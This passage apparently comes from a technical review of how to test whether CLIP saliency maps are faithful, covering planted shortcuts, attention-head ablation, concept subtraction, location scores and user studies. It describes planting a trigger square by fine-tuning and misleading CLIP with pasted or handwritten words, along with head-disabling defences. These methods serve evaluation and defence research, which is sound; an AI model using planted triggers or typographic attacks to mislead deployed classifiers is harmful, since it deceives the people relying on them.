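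Pasting the animal's original pixels back over the edited picture preserves its details but can leave a visible border and mismatched lighting. Repeating the test with a second editing program also helps because the two programs are unlikely to leave the same traces. Pasted text needs similar care. In the sticky-note study, models with at least 90% accuracy without writing predicted the digital word on an average of 495 images and the handwritten one on 359. They also predicted the digital word on 341 of those 359, so digital text identifies nearly all the images vulnerable to handwriting but exaggerates how often real handwriting misleads the models.

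### Shortcuts planted by training

The tester rarely knows what a model relies on in natural photographs, but training can create a case where this is known. For example, the tester can fine-tune CLIP on image-caption pairs in which a small yellow square appears in the corner of every picture captioned "duck" and in no others. The model can then learn to use the square as a shortcut. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* also uses triggers planted in this way.

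The tester must confirm that the model learned the shortcut. Adding the square to photographs of geese should change many labels to "duck", and removing it from photographs of ducks should lower their margin. The two-by-two design then shows how much the model still uses the duck itself. If the square adds 3.0 to the margin and the duck adds 0.5, a faithful map should give the square most of the heat. The original CLIP serves as a control. If adding the square hardly changes its margin, a map of that margin should give the square little heat.

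As with ROAR, retraining produces a different model, so a planted shortcut tests the mapping method but can't show what the original CLIP relies on. A bright square is also easy to find, and a method that finds it may still miss a shortcut that covers most of the image, such as water. The tester should therefore plant a textured backdrop as well. If the shortcut is a slight colour tint over the whole photograph, no heat map could show what mattered, because the tint has no particular location.

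### Disabling attention heads

The tester can also change the model and leave the image alone. Gandelsman and colleagues take the split by layer that underlies Grad-ECLIP down to single attention heads. Apart from some details of normalisation, the image embedding is then a sum,

$$u = \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h} + r$$

where $c_{l,h}$ is the direct contribution of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $r$ contains everything else. In mean-ablation, the tester replaces $c_{l,h}$ with its average over many images. This removes what the head contributes about this particular image but keeps its typical contribution. If a head adds 1.1 to the margin for one photograph and 0.9 on average, mean-ablation lowers the margin by 0.2, while setting the head to zero lowers it by 1.1.

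In three CLIP models, replacing the direct contributions of all the feed-forward blocks with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect. The earlier layers still mattered indirectly, because the later layers depended on their outputs, which the test left unchanged.

Gandelsman and colleagues then searched for text descriptions that matched each head's output. Some heads had a clear theme, such as colours, counting or locations. They disabled the location heads and measured accuracy on Waterbirds again. For comparison, they disabled ten random heads in five trials and reported the best result. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group.

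| Heads disabled | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Disabling the location heads in ViT-L raised the accuracy by 25.2 points, but disabling the best random selection of heads raised it by 10. The 15.2-point difference is better evidence than the full gain that the location heads contributed to the background shortcut. In the other two models, the difference was only 5 to 6 points. Some heads harm performance for reasons unrelated to any particular shortcut. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) disabled the 144 heads of a base-size CLIP model one at a time, and removing a single head improved average retrieval by up to 1.2%.

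Disabling a head can also remove features other than the one it is named for. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that CLIP learns many more concepts than it has heads, so each head encodes several. The paper splits ResNet versions of CLIP into pairs of one neuron and one head, and finds that a small share of the pairs matters most.

### Heads that transmit written words

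Pasted text allows a more specific test of heads, because the tester can both add the text and disable the heads that transmit it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how much of the class token's attention went to areas with text. They then disabled heads in that order, leaving a head disabled only if this improved accuracy on images with pasted words, and stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by more than 1 point. They zeroed only what these heads add to the class token, leaving what they add to the patches unchanged.

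Disabling at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with pasted words by up to 22 points. The search for these heads had used that kind of image, so photographs with real written words are a fairer test. On one such set, RTA-100, disabling the heads raised ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0%, while its accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images fell by 0.24 points.

Hufe and colleagues also shifted the attention of these heads in steps from the patches to the class token. The more attention they shifted, the less the pasted words affected the label. This gradual response is stronger evidence of a causal role than a single on/off comparison. One head also responded to ordinary ImageNet photographs that contained watermarks or copyright tags, so the same mechanism may affect unedited images.

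Liu and colleagues disable such heads only when their output is unusually large compared with that on images without text. Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, their interventions improved accuracy on images with pasted text by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on general images by up to 1%. Pasted words thus remain a problem for CLIP models in 2026, but a limited set of heads appears to transmit much of the words' effect.

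For testing saliency maps, comparing the model with and without these heads is more useful than the defence itself. Suppose the word "taxi" on the note raises the margin of "taxi" over "clock" by 5.0 in the intact model and by 1.0 with the heads disabled. A faithful method should assign the note much lower saliency in the second model. A map built from patch features, such as MaskCLIP's, would probably highlight the note almost as strongly as before, because the patches still contain the text.

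### Subtracting a concept from a sum

The concept-removal test in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, mentioned earlier, looks like an intervention but never runs CLIP on a changed input. The paper's method, EZPC, gives class $k$ and image $x$ a score that is a sum of concept contributions $s_j$. If the tester removes the set of concepts $J$, then

$$f(x,k) = \sum_j s_j, \qquad f'(x,k) = f(x,k) - \sum_{j \in J} s_j, \qquad f - f' = \sum_{j \in J} s_j$$

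The drop equals the removed terms for any image. The paper reports an average drop of 0.031 for the top concept and 0.226 for the top ten. These figures measure the size of the terms and would be the same if CLIP did not use the concepts.

The paper also reports that removing the top ten concepts changed the label of 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. This shows that a few terms can decide the label in the concept model. But the top ten are by definition the largest terms, so removing them was bound to lower the score more than removing random ones.

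How well the concept model serves as evidence about CLIP depends on how closely the two match. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the two models gave the same label for 92.9% of images on ImageNet-100, but for only 72.4% on the full ImageNet, so for more than a quarter of the full ImageNet images, the list of concepts explains a label that CLIP did not give. Even when the labels agree, CLIP may have produced its label in another way.

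Removing a concept's direction from CLIP's own image embedding is only a partial improvement. The embedding is now real, but the tester can still calculate the result without running the model again. If $v$, $t$ and $a$ are the unit-length image, prompt and concept vectors, removing $a$ from $v$ lowers the dot product $v \cdot t$ by exactly $(v \cdot a)(a \cdot t)$. To learn anything beyond this formula, the tester has to remove the concept from the image or from an earlier layer, then run CLIP from there.

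The direct effects of attention heads are also terms in a sum, but that sum exactly equals CLIP's embedding. The accuracy on Waterbirds was measured separately and could have risen or fallen.

### What each test can establish

| Test | What a clear result establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Object and background, two by two | How much each feature changes the margin in this image | Whether the edits were clean and the neutral version neutral |
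| Pasted word | That writing at a known place changes the label | Whether the method also finds less obvious features |
| Background swap | That the kind of setting affects the label | Which part of the setting matters |
| Planted shortcut | Whether the method finds a known cause | What the original CLIP relies on |
| Disabled heads | That these heads affect the score | Which image content they transmit, if they have several roles |
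| Subtracted concept | How large the term is in the concept model | Whether CLIP uses the concept |

Causal tests provide evidence about whether a saliency map is faithful only if they compare the effect the map predicts with the measured effect. A study can show convincingly that CLIP relies on backgrounds without providing evidence that its saliency maps are faithful.

### Backup features

Removing one feature at a time can miss a feature that has a substitute, as in the earlier example of the bill and the water. The two-by-two design can reveal such a feature. Suppose the margins for the water ouzel were 4.0 with both features, 3.5 with the bird only, 3.0 with the stream only and 0 with neither. Removing the stream from the full picture lowers the margin by just 0.5, so a tester who made only that edit would conclude that the stream hardly matters. But adding the stream to the picture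 with neither feature raises the margin by 3.0. The interaction is −2.5, so the two features largely duplicate each other, and a map that marks both may be right.

Attention heads can also duplicate each other. If two heads both carry the word on a note, disabling only one may change little. Hufe and colleagues' search skips any head whose disabling brings no further improvement, so it could miss both. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads with no clear theme on their own may have one in combination with others. The concept directions in EZPC also overlap heavily, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75, so much of what a concept represents remains after its term is removed.

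Later layers may also compensate for a disabled head. Comparing two kinds of ablation can help detect this. The first replaces only the head's direct contribution to the embedding, so the later layers run as before. The second disables the head in the running model, so the later layers receive the changed class token. If the margin falls by 1.0 in the first test and by 0.3 in the second, later layers have probably made up for part of the loss.

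The remedy is to remove features together as well as individually. A base-size CLIP model has 10,296 pairs of heads, so the tester will usually have to limit the search to heads that respond to the feature being tested. For image regions, the two-by-two design already includes the joint removal. If removing one feature has a large effect, that is strong evidence against a map that omits it, but a small effect is only weak evidence against a map that includes it until the tester has also removed the likely substitutes.

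## What object-location scores and user studies can show

Many papers support a saliency map by showing that it highlights the object named in the prompt, or that people find it helpful. A location score is computed using only the map and an outline or box around the object. It doesn't measure changes in the model's output score, so it is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than the tests described so far.

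### Four ways to score location

The pointing game counts a hit when the hottest pixel of the map lies inside the object's outline, and reports the share of images with a hit. Energy inside the object is the heat inside the outline divided by the total heat. The other two measures first turn the map into a mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the mask and the outline both treat as object or both treat as background. Overlap, usually called intersection over union (IoU), divides the area that the mask and the outline share by the total area that they cover:

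$$\text{Energy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} h_i}{\sum_i h_i}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap O|}{|B \cup O|}$$

Here $h_i$ is the heat at pixel $i$, $O$ is the object's area and $B$ is the mask made from the map. Suppose a photograph has 100 patches, and a duck covers 20 of them, including 2 for its bill.

| Patches marked by the map | Pointing game | Energy | Pixel accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
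| Whole duck (20) | Hit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bill only (2) | Hit | 100% | 82% | 10% |
| Water only (30) | Miss | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| None | No peak | Undefined | 80% | 0% |

If the label depends on the bill, the faithful map has an overlap of only 10%. If the label depends on the water, the faithful map fails on every measure and has a lower pixel accuracy than an empty map.

Location scores therefore test the model and the map together. A fault in either can lower the score, and two faults can cancel out and produce a high score, as when the model relies on the water and the map wrongly marks the duck.

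Some papers still treat object-location scores as measures of faithfulness. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and overlap among the measures of fidelity, alongside deletion and insertion. *SL-CBM* (2026) calls overlap with an outline "locality faithfulness" and weights it by the model's classification accuracy, which makes the score depend even more on the model. To stop large salient regions from inflating the result, it also adds a version of overlap that divides by only the area the map marks, which would give the bill-only map a score of 100%.

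### Where the rankings part company

Zhao and colleagues measured how well saliency maps located objects in 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. They state that these tests do not measure faithfulness. The table compares these location scores with the insertion-minus-deletion scores from the full ImageNet validation set.

| Method | Pointing game | Energy | Overlap | Insertion minus deletion |
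|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.287 | 0.137 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weight | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.331 | 0.118 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.347 | 0.070 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.248 | 0.049 |
| GAME | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| M2IB | 0.264 | 0.356 | 0.147 | −0.028 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.125 | −0.074 |
| Rollout | 0.138 | 0.284 | 0.011 | −0.128 |
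| Last-layer attention | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.001 | −0.134 |

CLIP Surgery has the best overlap but only about half of Grad-ECLIP's insertion-minus-deletion score. Its heat is nearly even across the whole object, which raises its overlap. The two scores also conflict within Grad-ECLIP, where adding the spatial weight lowers the overlap from 0.331 to 0.287 but improves the insertion-minus-deletion score.

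M2IB puts 35.6% of its heat inside the object and MaskCLIP only 14.1%, yet MaskCLIP scores better on insertion minus deletion. One possible reason is that energy depends on how much heat is in the background, while deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. In the 100-patch photograph, a map with a value of 1.0 on the duck and 0.1 elsewhere has an energy of 71%. Adding 0.5 to every patch reduces the energy to 38% without changing the order.

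The pointing game ranks the methods almost exactly as insertion minus deletion does. Leaving out the variant of Grad-ECLIP, the rank correlation with insertion minus deletion across the eight methods is 0.98 for the pointing game, 0.90 for overlap and 0.71 for energy. CLIP usually relying on the object in ImageNet photographs would explain this agreement, because a method that finds what CLIP uses would then usually find the object. But the agreement is an average over thousands of ordinary photographs, so it gives little reassurance about the unusual images where CLIP relies on background such as water, which are often the ones users want to find.

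Zhao and colleagues report a pixel accuracy of only 2.8% for last-layer attention, although a map that barely overlaps the object would normally get much of the background right by leaving it unmarked. They probably counted pixels differently, so their values for CLIP Surgery (75.5%) and Grad-ECLIP (70.6%) may not be comparable with those from other studies.

The resolution of a map can also affect the pointing game. If software enlarges a patch map without smoothing, all 256 pixels in the highest-scoring 16×16-pixel patch share the top value. A rule that counts a hit when any of them touches the object favours coarse maps over fine ones. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives new mapping methods from game theory, reports location results for a configuration selected by its location score. Such tuning is reasonable for finding objects, but it can favour maps that look right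 over maps that describe the model.

### Medical images

A good classifier of medical images ought to rely on the diseased area that a radiologist has marked, so location scores can seem trustworthy on these images. Wang and colleagues compared saliency maps with the boxes radiologists drew on the MS-CXR chest X-rays. M2IB had the highest average overlap, 22.59%, narrowly ahead of GAME (21.65%) and plain gradients (21.60%). RISE reached 10.97% and Grad-CAM 5.56%.

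The maximum possible overlap may be well below 100%, so an overlap of 22.59% may be better than it sounds. Wang and colleagues marked the areas above a 75% threshold. If this means the quarter of the pixels with the highest saliency, and a box covers 10% of the image, even a perfectly placed mask has an overlap of only 40%, and a random one has about 8%. They also note that a perfect map can score low if the model is bad at extracting useful information from X-rays. By the same reasoning, M2IB's small lead is not evidence that its maps are more faithful. GAME and plain gradients have nearly identical overlaps, but GAME had more than twice the average drop in confidence on the same dataset.

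*XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven CLIP-style models on chest X-rays and found that localization accuracy depended strongly on the model. On the ChestX-ray14 dataset, the pointing game's hit rate ranged from 7.4% for the original CLIP to 61.6% for CARZero, a model trained on chest X-rays. Across the seven models, classification performance accounted for 92% of the variation in pointing accuracy. Part of the difference between models may come from how the maps were made, because the benchmark used cross-attention for some models and image-text similarity for others.

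The size of the target also matters. CARZero's hit rate was 99.3% for enlarged hearts and 24.1% for nodules, which are much smaller. A random peak would also hit a heart more often than a nodule, so each rate should be compared with the chance level for that finding. The choice of threshold affected the results too. Using the best threshold instead of a fixed 0.5 raised the Dice score, a measure closely related to overlap, by 11.8 points for DeViDe, another of the X-ray models, but by only 0.4 points for BiomedCLIP.

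Training can improve how well a saliency map locates an object without clearly making the map more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a conventional classifier on brain scans from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with a version designed to make the Grad-CAM map move with the image when the image is flipped or cropped.

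| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Energy inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Insertion scores improved and deletion scores got worse, but both differences were small compared with the variation between test groups. For pituitary tumours, both models were more than 94% accurate even though the map's hottest pixel fell on the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Earlier work showed that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other anatomy and from the slice of the brain shown in the scan. The heat outside the tumour could therefore mean that the map is wrong, or that it correctly shows the model using a shortcut.

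Location scores need controls just as deletion scores do. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested medical models that generate text. They moved each radiologist's box to another part of the X-ray and repeated the measurement. In one model, the attention map covered the true boxes slightly less (0.037) than the shifted boxes (0.042) or distant random ones (0.052). These models work differently from CLIP, but the same controls also suit zero-shot classifiers.

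They also checked whether one specialist model used the marked region, by hiding either the radiologist's box or a random region of the same size. On one dataset, hiding the box reduced the model's margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random region did. On another, the difference was only 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. This check should come before interpreting a location score, because if hiding the object has no more effect than hiding a random region, there is no reason to expect a faithful map to highlight the object.

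### Paintings and human rankings

Schneider's study of paintings combined location scores with human judgments. The location test used IconArt, which has 10 classes such as "angel" and "Saint Sebastian", and ArtDL, which has 59. Both collections have boxes around figures and symbols. For each map, the software kept the areas with heat above a threshold, drew a box around the largest connected area, and counted a success if this box overlapped the correct one by at least 30%.

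| Method | IconArt | ArtDL |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 28.8% | 52.3% |
| LeGrad | 27.2% | 43.8% |
| ScoreCAM | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| gScoreCAM | 23.4% | 38.2% |
| LayerCAM | 17.8% | 24.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 13.9% | 26.8% |

Schneider used the threshold that gave each method its best result on each collection. This avoids penalising a method for an unsuitable threshold, but someone without bounding boxes to check against could not choose a threshold this way. The success rate depended heavily on object size. On ArtDL, CLIP Surgery located 74.9% of large objects and 20.7% of those covering less than 1% of the picture. LeGrad's results partly reflect its different encoder.

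In the human study, 33 students from two German universities looked at seven artworks with two prompts each. They first marked the regions they considered relevant to the prompt, then ranked the seven maps by how well each matched those regions. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest on average. Schneider measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet painting and 0.71 for a snake, but low for "lustful", which has no obvious location.

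These rankings measure plausibility by design, because the participants compared the maps with their own opinions. The participants also made mistakes, often marking other women in Botticelli's *Lamentation* as the Virgin Mary, so a map that correctly picked out only the Virgin could have lost points. The human rankings broadly agree with the location scores, but this adds little evidence about CLIP, since both are higher when a map's heat falls where people see the object. Schneider did not run deletion or insertion tests and warns that a legible map can be deceptive.

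### Asking people to predict the model

In Zhao and colleagues' user study, participants saw an image and two captions and guessed which caption CLIP would score higher. This is a better question than which map people prefer, because it has a correct answer that comes from the model.

Each of the 34 participants judged ten images, five without saliency maps and then five with Grad-ECLIP maps for both captions. Before each half, they saw a few examples with CLIP's scores. Across participants, every image appeared equally often with and without maps. Average accuracy rose from 67.6% (115 of 170 answers) without maps to 80.0% (136 of 170) with them.

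The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the reported $p$ of 0.032 suggests. That value matches a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The usual two-sided test gives a $p$ of about 0.066 for the same data, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 26 percentage points. Ten images are also a small sample of the images CLIP might be given.

The order of the conditions is a bigger problem. The maps always came second, so that they would not influence participants' first impressions of CLIP. By then, participants had practised on five images and seen more examples of CLIP's scores, which could have improved their guesses without any maps. Swapping the images between the two halves does not remove this effect. A stronger study would randomly assign people to see no maps, Grad-ECLIP maps or control maps in the second half. Control maps are needed because highlighting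 any object might prompt people to look more carefully.

Prediction tasks can also target a specific shortcut. For the water ouzel, the tester could ask participants whether CLIP would still choose the right label if the bird stood on a lawn, then edit the image and run the model. A map that neatly highlights the bird would lead people to answer yes, and CLIP's output on the edited image would show whether they were right.

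Even a good result in a user study would be indirect evidence of faithfulness, since people may guess correctly from the photograph alone. They may also misread a faithful map. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps sometimes helped, but often had no effect or made performance worse. The benefits were usually limited to cases where the AI was wrong if the task was to judge the AI, and to cases where it was right if the task was to judge the image. A study should therefore include both correct and incorrect labels and report the results for each separately.

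Few studies in some medical fields do this much testing. The systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* found that five of its 14 studies only checked whether explanations looked plausible, and none measured how explanations affected mammogram readers or clinical work.

### Good uses of location scores

Location scores are the right measure when the goal is to locate something. If someone wants to outline ducks without training a new model, overlap with hand-drawn outlines measures success directly, whether or not CLIP's label depended on the duck pixels. CLIP Surgery may be a better choice than Grad-ECLIP for this task.

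Object-location scores can also catch gross failures. If an object stands on a plain backdrop and hiding it removes nearly all of the margin, a map with most of its heat in an empty corner is almost certainly wrong. The cause may be a simple bug, such as swapping the rows and columns of the patch grid. A few dozen such images provide a quick check before a long deletion test.

Object-location scores are also reasonable for comparing models, provided that the mapping method stays the same. If one CLIP version's maps show much less heat on the animals than another's, that version may rely more on the background, and researchers can then test this with edited images.

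A location score is evidence of faithfulness when the outline marks a region that has been shown by measurement to affect the classifier's output. For example, in sticky-note photographs where the writing strongly affected the margin, the tester can apply the same energy and overlap formulas, using the writing as the target instead of the object.
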